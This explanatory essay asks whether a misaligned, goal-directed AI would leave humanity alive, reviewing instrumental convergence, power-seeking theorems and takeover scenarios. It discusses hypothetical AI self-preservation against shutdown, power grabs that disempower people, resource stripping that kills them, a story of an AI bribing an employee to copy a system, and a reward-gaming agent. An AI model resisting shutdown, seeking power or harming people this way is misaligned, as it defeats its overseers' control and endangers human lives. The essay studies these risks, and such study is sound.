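# Could a goal-directed AI be compatible with continued human existence, and how likely is it?

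## What would it mean for a goal-directed AI to be compatible with human existence?

A powerful goal-directed AI counts as compatible with human existence if humanity survives alongside it, even if people no longer run their own affairs. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades over whether humanity could survive alongside an AI that is far more capable than people and pursues its own goals. Some expect such an AI to kill everyone, mostly as a by-product of whatever else it is doing. Others think it might take power but leave most people alive, and some critics see no good argument that it would seek power at all.

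The argument reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post on X warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Within days, both Democrats and Republicans in Congress were calling for action, as Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

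### Goal-directed AI and utility functions

A goal-directed AI, or optimiser, picks its actions because it predicts that they will bring about outcomes it ranks highly. A satellite navigation program does this on a small scale. It predicts the arrival time for each possible route and picks the route with the earliest, and when an accident closes a road it computes another way to the same place. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, similarly defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever kind of software pursues it. An AI can be goal-directed in this sense without having feelings, just as the navigation program has none about arriving, but a common first reaction is that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How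 worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says this was his main argument in January 2025, and he now counts his arguments from that time among those that "would provoke eye rolls" from people who know the subject.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that starts with systems that only react. Next come systems that can restate a goal but easily lose hold of it, then systems that keep a goal through one short task, and finally systems that keep it despite distractions. The AI in the extinction argument would sit at the top of this scale or beyond it. Developers may not need to build such an AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Eric Drexler's argument that a growing collection of automated research tools could reach superhuman ability without containing any agent that plans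 towards a goal. The review also reports an opposing worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern that competing organisations may find agents too useful to forgo, because an AI helps people more as they hand it more tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that developers increasingly deploy AI in autonomous, long-running work. This trend fits the worry better than it fits Drexler's proposal.

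A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers that outcome. Suppose a family is choosing between a picnic and a museum. It gives a dry picnic 10, a rained-out picnic 0, and the museum 6 in any weather. To compare the plans, it multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products:

expected utility of a plan = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome under that plan × utility of the outcome)

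With a 30 per cent chance of rain, the picnic scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than the museum. With a 50 per cent chance it scores 5, which is less. The colour of the museum's doors is not part of the calculation, so repainting them cannot change the choice. An agent is indifferent to people in the same sense when its utility does not depend at all on what happens to them. A hostile agent, by contrast, would score an outcome higher because people died in it.

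Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to argue that advanced AI systems would come to behave as if they had utility functions. An agent whose choices fit no such function wastes resources by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up anywhere better, and a self-improving AI would have reason to remove such faults from itself. But the inference from the theorem to real machines is weaker than it looks. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone ready to exploit them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that expected-utility maximisation may not be a good model of artificial agents.

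### Misalignment and the orthogonality thesis

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or conduct go against what its developers intended. Thorstad recounts a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The researchers had specified something close to what they wanted, but the small difference was enough to produce behavior they didn't intend.

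On Thorstad's account, an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would already be misaligned. The extinction argument requires a far more misaligned AI, one that gives so little weight to the fate of humanity, or so much to something else, that it would accept humanity's ruin to get what it wants. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, accordingly restricts the term "misaligned" to AIs that go "egregiously" against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls, so a dictator with an obedient AI is a different danger. Good behaviour does not settle whether a system is misaligned. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with the wrong goals may still act helpfully while doing so serves those goals.

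According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If this is right, we cannot rely on a clever enough machine to see that its goals are foolish. Similarly, an accountant can use the same command of tax law to serve a children's hospital or a money launderer, and getting better at the work does not make the accountant switch clients. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligence that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that maximises the number of paperclips.

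In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would obey, an agent might plan superbly without being able to grasp them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that paperclip scenarios are "highly unrealistic" because intelligence evolved together with values, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but it would reassure people about AI only if training tied a machine's intelligence to human welfare in a comparable way, and the biology alone gives no reason to think so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) seems about right in saying that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, human welfare included.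 The thesis removes one reason for comfort, but because it concerns only what is possible, it does not establish how likely developers are to produce an AI with dangerous goals.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources, power and staying in operation. If so, some of an AI's behaviour might be predictable even if it could have almost any goal. The idea began with Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), which described tendencies that advanced AI systems would have "unless explicitly counteracted". In a lecture, Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot that would resist being unplugged because it could then no longer play chess. Bostrom named the idea in 2012 and listed five common means: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking,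 better technology and more resources. Similarly, nearly all people find money useful, though their aims differ enormously. Thorstad accepts this but points out that not everyone robs banks to get it.

### The range of outcomes

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Greenblatt's definition excludes cases where an AI gains power by compensating people for it and largely keeps its side of the deal. Takeover and extinction are separate events, and several outcomes lie between human control and extinction.

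| Outcome | Who is alive | Who decides the future | Compatible with human existence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humanity | People, who can correct the AI or switch it off | Yes |
| Shared power | Humanity | People and AI systems, each with real influence | Yes |
| Survival without power | Most or all people | AI systems | Yes |
| Mass death with survivors | A fraction of humanity | Probably AI systems | Yes, in the barest sense |
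| Extinction | No one | AI systems, if they last | No |

Disempowerment means the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. It can therefore describe any of the last three rows.

Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human being within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. Under this definition, people who consent to having their minds transferred into computers are still alive, but people count as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their informed consent so thoroughly that they become someone else. A forecaster who defines extinction differently could expect the same events and report a different chance of extinction.

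People also disagree about which difference in the table matters most. In the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* and the discussion beneath it, Nate Soares allows that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but thinks this matters little compared with the loss of everything else humanity could have done with the universe. For him, most of the loss has already happened if humanity survives without power. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. On that view, the important difference is between survival without power and mass death.

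### The questions inside the question

"Will AI kill everyone?" bundles four questions together. Does anyone build a very capable goal-directed AI? Is it misaligned? Does it gain power over humanity? Does it then leave people alive? The last of these calls for a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. A passenger boarding an ordinary flight has a tiny chance of dying on it. Given that the plane has flown into a mountain, the chance is close to certainty. Both figures are correct, and nobody would confuse them. For extinction through AI takeover the figures combine by multiplication:

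P(extinction through takeover) = P(such an AI exists) × P(it is misaligned, given that it exists) × P(takeover, given a misaligned AI) × P(extinction, given takeover)

A hypothetical researcher who puts the chance of takeover at 10 per cent, and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 50 per cent, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction by this route. The same researcher could honestly answer "how likely is doom?" with 5, 10 or 50 per cent, depending on whether "doom" means extinction, takeover, or extinction once a takeover has happened.

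The third question often depends on whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no opponent can stop it. How an AI wins also affects who survives. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, argues in the discussion of Soares's essay that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is conflict among powerful AI systems, each under pressure to develop fast or grab resources in order to win. Soares does not expect such drawn-out fights and attributes the disagreement to different views of how hard it would be for a single AI to get decisively ahead.

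As Thorstad presents it, a well-known argument by Joe Carlsmith has six premises, which run from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to the full disempowerment of humanity and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. None of the premises is about whether anyone survives, so a probability for Carlsmith's conclusion is not a probability of extinction.

Public discussion reduces all this to p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds that "doom" generally means extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on the speaker. People who quote a single number are therefore often estimating different things, and averaging the figures below would not give a meaningful probability. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei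 and Allen, 2026), Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, while Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks spoke in the same exchange of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a number for things going "really, really badly". *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which disputes that extinction is nearly certain, gives one number for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and a higher one for other ways in which the use of AI might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Greenblatt's estimate for extinction, around one in four, applies only if a takeover has already happened.

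### The main camps

Thorstad and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow think the argument that AI agents would seek power is unproven, because showing that power is useful for most goals does not show that agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Christiano and Greenblatt consider AI takeover plausible and human extinction uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds a superhuman AI.

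The second and third of these positions differ mostly on the fourth question, and the difference does not come from optimism about control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Greenblatt also expects that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep humans alive. Soares concedes that the argument from indifference does not establish its conclusion by itself, and that it needs the further claim that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all. Christiano and Greenblatt reject that claim.

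## Why would an AI that does not care about people harm them?

An AI that is indifferent to people could harm them while pursuing some other goal, because it has no reason to avoid doing so. A builder digging foundations has nothing against the worms in the soil, but will kill any that are in the way rather than give anything up to save them. According to the argument from indifference, people would be in much the same position if a very powerful AI had some use for the Earth and did not care who lived on it.

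### How people could be in the way

Soares makes the case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, starting from Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Living things store energy, which is why animals eat them, and an AI with almost any large project could finish it sooner with more energy. Soares's example is an AI that sends probes to other galaxies. The expansion of the universe is carrying those galaxies out of reach, so probes that leave sooner or fly faster will get to more of them.

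An AI could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with enough collectors to capture most of the light, the Earth would freeze. Christiano, replying beneath the essay, thinks it is more important and more plausible that an AI building up industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate with the by-products. Waste heat alone could do a lot of damage. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly microscopic self-copying robots could turn the world's living matter into more robots. A conversion slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would take some 20 months, and a faster one would produce more warming. Freitas found this reassuring because the authorities would notice the heat in time to act, but it is less reassuring if they no longer have the power to stop the conversion.

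Soares's remaining reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if humanity does not. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. The killing would be deliberate, though still without malice. Christiano considers this motive most plausible for a fairly weak AI, whereas an advanced one could keep people harmless for a negligible share of its resources. An AI only slightly ahead of people would therefore have the most reason to kill them to prevent a rival, but it would also be the least able to do so.

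### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the point about matter and energy mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They try to predict whether an AI's plans will involve taking resources, without predicting the plans themselves. They argue that this is possible even if the AI is far cleverer than they are, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can be very confident about who will win without being able to predict the program's next move.

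The universe in the model consists of n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, which could represent anything from a desert to a city. The agent then chooses an action for every region, and a region's current state and the action chosen for it determine its next state.

The agent also has resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. Its available actions in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and an action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones. Resources include tools and techniques as well as fuel. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until it has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there.

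Only the final state of the universe counts towards the agent's utility, and the total is the sum of a separate score for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy ends with the highest U. It is indifferent to region i if that region's score, Uᵢ, is the same whatever state the region is in. Suppose people live in region 7, and the agent scores the region at 4 whether it contains a city or bare rock. What happens to the city then doesn't change the region's score, so anything the agent does there is for the sake of other regions.

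The theorems concern plans that produce new resources and return any they borrow. An action is "null" if it produces no new resources. A free lunch is a plan for one region that needs no resources to start, never loses any, and at some point produces new ones. A cheap lunch is the same except that it may borrow from the agent's stock, provided it returns what it borrowed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate enough to replace it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, because every step must return whatever it used. A project that took a year to return the resources it used would qualify only if the whole year counted as one step. A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it borrows only what the strategy leaves idle in the other regions.

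Theorem 1 states that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy is compatible with a "cheap lunch" there, then at least one optimal strategy includes taking some action in that region.

This result is weak because, although the agent loses nothing by taking the lunch, a strategy that leaves the region alone may be just as good. To get a stronger result, let u be the highest total the agent can reach in all the other regions without any resources from region i. Let v be a total it can reach in those other regions by using what a cheap lunch in region i provides.

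By Theorem 2, if the agent is indifferent to region i and v > u, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

A strategy that takes nothing from region i scores at most u in the other regions, plus a constant c for region i. A strategy that takes the lunch scores v + c, which is higher because v is greater than u. This proves that the best strategy must take something from region i.

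The last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but only to a limited extent. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Uᵢ, which is the most the agent could lose by ruining the region.

Theorem 3: if v > u + Δᵢ, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

A slight concern for a region is therefore no guarantee that the agent will leave it alone, if the gains elsewhere are large enough.

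### Six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of symbols, each 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the symbol into an X. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by a weight for that region.

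Suppose a universe has only two regions, g and h, of three bits each. Region g starts as 0 0 0. People live in region h, which starts as 1 0 1, and they like it that way. The agent starts with no energy and gives g a weight of 1 and h a weight of 0.

If the agent leaves h alone, it can burn one bit of g and use the energy to turn another into a 1. Burning the third bit would leave no bit to spend the energy on, so the agent scores 1. If it instead burns all three bits of h, it has three units of energy, turns g into 1 1 1 and scores 3. In the notation of Theorem 2, u is 1 and v is 3. No other strategy reaches 3, so the agent burns everything in h.

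The outcome for h changes as its weight rises:

| Weight of h | g at the end | h at the end | Agent's total | Best total if h stays 1 0 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 | X X X | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 1 1 | X X X | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 1 X | 1 X 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 X X | 1 1 1 | 7 | 5 |

Region h never ends as 1 0 1. At a weight of 0.4, the agent values the 1s in h but burns them because it values a 1 in g more. At 0.6, it keeps the 1s and burns only the 0. At 2, it takes nothing from h and spends energy there, but it changes the 0 that people wanted to keep.

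Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a real agent built like this would be unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's own. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the theorems do not support this claim of independence, and that human designers would naturally give the human region a large weight. He is right about the theorems, but the large weight does not fully answer the concern, because in the bottom row of the table it helps the people in h only if they wanted more 1s. Soares adds that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people in the right way. If so, the designers of a real AI cannot simply increase a weight, and the dispute is about how hard alignment is.

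### Why wouldn't it just go somewhere else?

Space contains vastly more matter and energy than the Earth, and many people conclude that a powerful AI would not bother with us. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argues that humans can live only in "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet", while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects them to leave the Earth for good, much as nearly all of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

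However, the agent does not have to choose between the asteroids and the Earth. Someone who sees a £50 note and a £5 note on the pavement picks up both, unless stopping for the £5 note would mean missing something better. Similarly, in the model, the agent strips the Earth if it gains more than it loses by doing so, even though the asteroids are richer. Plentiful resources elsewhere would protect us only if they gave the agent everything it could use, so that v was no higher than u. Tipler's own comparison fits this answer better than it fits his conclusion, because hundreds of millions of people still live in East Africa and farm the land.

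Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an AI would find it worthwhile to strip the Earth for resources. An average square metre of land holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter, roughly as much as three litres of petrol, and receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The figures come from Freitas, who assumed about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre, at 10 million joules per kilogram, and compared that energy with eight hours of clear midday sunlight.

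These numbers support the conclusion, but mainly because an indifferent AI would gain much more from the ground that people use than from the atoms in their bodies. At 10 million joules per kilogram, the body of a 70-kilogram person holds about as much energy as 70 square metres of ground receives from the Sun in one day. Burning all the living matter on a plot would yield as much energy as ten days of its sunlight, and the AI could do this only once. Over a year, the sunlight could provide more than 36 times as much. Freitas also assumes that rebuilding living matter into machines takes about 100 million joules per kilogram, ten times what it yields as fuel. People would therefore be more likely to die because they had lost their farmland than because an AI wanted their bodies for fuel.

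Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that humans already get more resources from the biosphere than they use to extract them, so a more capable agent should be able to do the same. That seems right for undefended land. But if an AI had to fight a war for the land, it might use more resources than it gained until it had a decisive strategic advantage. In their model, the agent trades with people as long as trade brings in more than force would.

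An AI that went into space would still have reason to use the Sun, which contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us and is only eight light-minutes away (*on eating the sun*, 2025). Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, estimates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for us. A completely indifferent agent would still have a reason to close the gap, but an agent with even the faintest concern for people might leave it open.

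### From the theorems to the real world

A non-null action need not kill anyone. If an AI took and used one lorryload of sand from the Sahara, that would be a non-null action in the human region, but nobody would notice. The agent in the six-bit example burned all of h only because it had a use for every unit of energy. If g had started as 1 1 0, the agent would have needed only one unit, and could have reached its best possible score with two of the three bits in h still intact. To conclude that an AI would take everything, one has to assume that more resources always help it and that even the last of them are worth collecting.

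Thorstad makes a similar point about agents that do care about people. Such an agent would sometimes move resources from one region to another, as governments do all the time, and he finds this neither surprising nor threatening. The argument for catastrophe requires the agent to prefer a transfer so large that it permanently disempowers humanity, which the theorems do not establish. Thorstad accepts the result for agents with no concern for people at all but finds it unoriginal. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he cares little for their welfare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves write that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found the informal argument obvious.

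The model also simplifies the world in several ways. Utility is a sum over regions, so the agent cannot make the value of one region depend on what happens in another. For example, it cannot value a library in one region only if its readers are alive in another. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that results built on such specific assumptions about regions and resources give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. The agent also always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this assumes the agent is more or less omniscient, and that the theorems may reveal little about what a real, limited program would find. Finally, the agent faces no opponents, except other agents whose actions it can already foresee.

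Some of these simplifications make the model too gloomy, but others omit ways an AI could harm people. An action in one region can affect another only through the agent's stock of resources, so there is no smoke, waste heat or poisoned water. The model therefore leaves out the risk of industry ruining people's habitat, which Christiano thinks matters more than the loss of the Sun. It also has no good way to represent the fear of a rival AI. The theorems make precise only the first of Soares's reasons, so someone who rejected the model completely could still worry about the others.

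A comment on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a blog post that explains the proofs informally, gives a roughly correct account of what the result can show. Instrumental convergence is a claim about the world, so nobody can prove it as a theorem. Researchers can only build toy models in which it happens and ask how much the result depends on the models' details and how closely the models resemble reality. The commenter still expected instrumental convergence to happen in a wide range of such models.

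### Routes that need no indifferent maximiser

Christiano thinks an AI could kill everyone for resources because it did not care about them at all, but he considers three other explanations more likely. People might die in a war between AI systems. Weak AI systems might kill a great many people during a takeover, for instance by carrying out threats. Or an AI might have preferences that happen to be bad for us, such as wanting the Earth in particular as a data centre, being impatient to start colonising space, or disliking humans.

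*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers a wider range of cases. It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and divides omnicides into five categories: those nobody intended, and those intended by a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. The intended categories include cases where the intention was to kill only some people but nearly everyone died as a result. Every possible case falls into at least one category, and the paper includes a short story for each category.

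In the story where no one intends harm, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main producers and consumers. Landowners in one region after another find that solar panels pay better than crops. People have too little money to outbid the machines for the land that grows their food and too few votes to change the rules, and most of those who remain starve within a few years. No single agent is maximising anything across the universe. The land goes to the machines through ordinary commercial decisions because, as the energy figures suggest, sunlit ground is worth more to machines than the crops people grow on it.

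The three stories about human intent depend even less on an AI's goals, because the machines in them may do exactly what their owners want. In the first, two states program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when the other side crosses a red line, and each counterattack crosses another until the war is global. In the second, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. In the third, a group that wants humanity dead rehearses its attack in a simulated world until the plan no longer goes wrong.

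In the last story, a social media AI develops a goal of surviving and bribes an employee of another company to hand over a copy of a more general system. The two AIs win a war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors entertained. Once their robots can run the economy without people, they harvest the biosphere, including humans, for material to build new machines. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional omnicide, although the ending closely resembles what Soares predicts from indifference. Soares's own reasons would fall into both of their categories. If an AI used up the sunlight and people froze, the omnicide would be unintentional, but it would be intentional if the AI killed people to prevent a rival.

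These stories are illustrations, with no probabilities attached. Each requires a long chain of things to go wrong, and listing every possible case doesn't establish how likely any of them is. But they do affect how to read a probability of extinction through takeover, because a war between obedient drone fleets or an engineered plague could kill everyone without any misaligned AI or takeover. The total risk of extinction from AI must therefore be at least a little higher than that probability.

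## Would most possible goals lead an AI to take power from people?

The argument from indifference applies only to an AI that does not care about people. Some researchers have tried to show more generally that most of the goals an AI could have would favour gaining power. If so, it seems we could predict that an AI would probably seek power without knowing anything about its goals. This is a counting argument, which estimates how likely something is by counting the possible cases in which it happens. For example, a fair die will probably not land on six, because five of its six faces show something else. That works because each face is equally likely to come up. It is much less clear that anything similar is true of goals.

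### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical version of this argument. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and at each step collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. The agent maximizes its total reward, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

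Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a switch that shuts it down permanently. The other leads to a hall, from which it can enter a library, a garden or a workshop, and it stays forever in whichever it picks. The robot is so patient that only the reward of its final state matters. If its reward function gives shutdown 10, the library 6, the garden 3 and the workshop 0, it shuts itself down.

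The same four numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, which together form the orbit of the original reward function. The 10 is assigned to shutdown in 6 of them and to one of the rooms in the other 18. Three-quarters of the orbit therefore favours staying on, even though the original function favoured shutdown. With 99 rooms instead of three, the share would be 99 per cent.

A pairing explains this. If we take any reward function in the orbit that favours shutdown and swap shutdown's number with the library's, the new function favours the library. No two functions turn into the same one, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. Swapping with the garden and the workshop gives two more groups, so the functions that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by three to one. The general theorem uses the same idea. If one set of options contains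 a copy of another once we relabel some states, and the agent can't reach either set by a different route, then in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average, over reward functions, of (best total reward from that state − reward of the state itself)

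The subtraction leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three.

The action that leads to more power is not always the best one for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals. Pursuing extra options can delay an agent in reaching its goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theory to agents that do not always find the best action, including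 some that learn. Its result is still about most objectives in a family, so it does not predict what any particular agent will do.

Even if an AI avoids being shut down, it does not necessarily take power from people. A robot that goes to the library, for example, has not taken anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, in a passage Thorstad quotes, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it.

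### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow represents these desires by assigning a number to each "world", meaning a complete way things could turn out. The numbers are drawn at random under three conditions: every world has the same expected number, a number above the average is as likely as one equally far below it, and knowing how much Sia values one world doesn't help us predict how much it values another.

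For any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. But when there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the one Sia most prefers, and Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. It values an uncertain act at the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and averages are rarely extreme. In the same way, one die shows a six more often than two dice average six. If the numbers follow a bell curve with spread σ, the value of an act has this spread:

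spread of an act's value = σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of its results)

An act with a certain result has a spread of σ, and a fair coin toss between two results has a spread of about 0.71σ. If Sia can choose one of two certain results or a coin toss between two others, the coin toss is best about 30 per cent of the time and each certain result about 35 per cent. This bias is small. In Gallow's own example, three acts have chances of being best of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow also proves that with n acts, no act has a chance below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

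Sia is also biased towards keeping its own desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and could first change its desires so that it would definitely choose *a*. Changing them is best only if Sia values getting *a* with new desires above getting either *a* or *b* with its old ones. If all three values come from the same distribution, this happens one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

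Finally, Sia is biased towards choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days and ends when Sia takes one. Sia takes the first prize only if it is the best of the ten, so it waits nine times out of ten. This bias can be large, but it is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Because playing can lead to more choices, Sia is more likely to play if its desires are random.

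Gallow finds that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Trying to kill everyone might leave a lot to chance, because it is hard to predict how people would respond. A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing decisions on it. And an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. If you ask people for a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. The bias towards keeping desires comes closest to the usual worry, because an agent with this bias may not let people shut it down to change its goals.

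Several readers who commented on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected to the assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent, because an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will surely like a world with a million and one about as much. Another commenter argued that nearly all of the best plans could begin with "improve technology", even though any two complete plans may be equally likely to be the better one.

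Suppose a delivery robot on a long street has ten moves, and on each it can go one metre forward, go one metre back or stay put. On its first move only, it can fetch a bicycle instead, and each later move forward or back then covers ten metres. Its goal is to finish as close as possible to some spot within 90 metres, with every spot equally likely. Fetching the bicycle is the best first move for every spot more than 15 metres away, which is five-sixths of them.

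Now suppose the robot instead gives every complete sequence of moves its own independent random value. Each of the four first moves leads to the same number of sequences, so the bicycle is the best first move only a quarter of the time. It is still just as useful for getting down the street, but hardly any of these random goals are about getting anywhere. Real goals seem much more like the first kind, so Gallow's assumption probably makes power look less useful than it is. Gallow replied to the commenter that two biases work against each other in such cases. More plans begin with steps that open up options, but those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which effect would be larger.

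### When the prize is absolute power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* does not use the independence assumption. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random. The method of drawing them must not favour some outcomes over others, rule anything out, or produce an agent that values every outcome equally. Tarsney defines the agent's power as the range of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

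If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, even if getting there involves some sacrifice or risk. For example, someone with £20 can buy everything they could buy with £10, and more. Tarsney thinks staying alive, gaining information and acquiring money or energy all roughly fit this pattern. Gallow considers such results uninteresting, because birthday candles are also useful to have if there is no downside, and nobody expects a superintelligence to carry them around.

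Real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one-sixth each. An "easy to please" agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, does better in the first position. A "hard to please" agent, which values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, does better in the second.

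| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so we cannot predict the choice without knowing something about how the agent got its goals.

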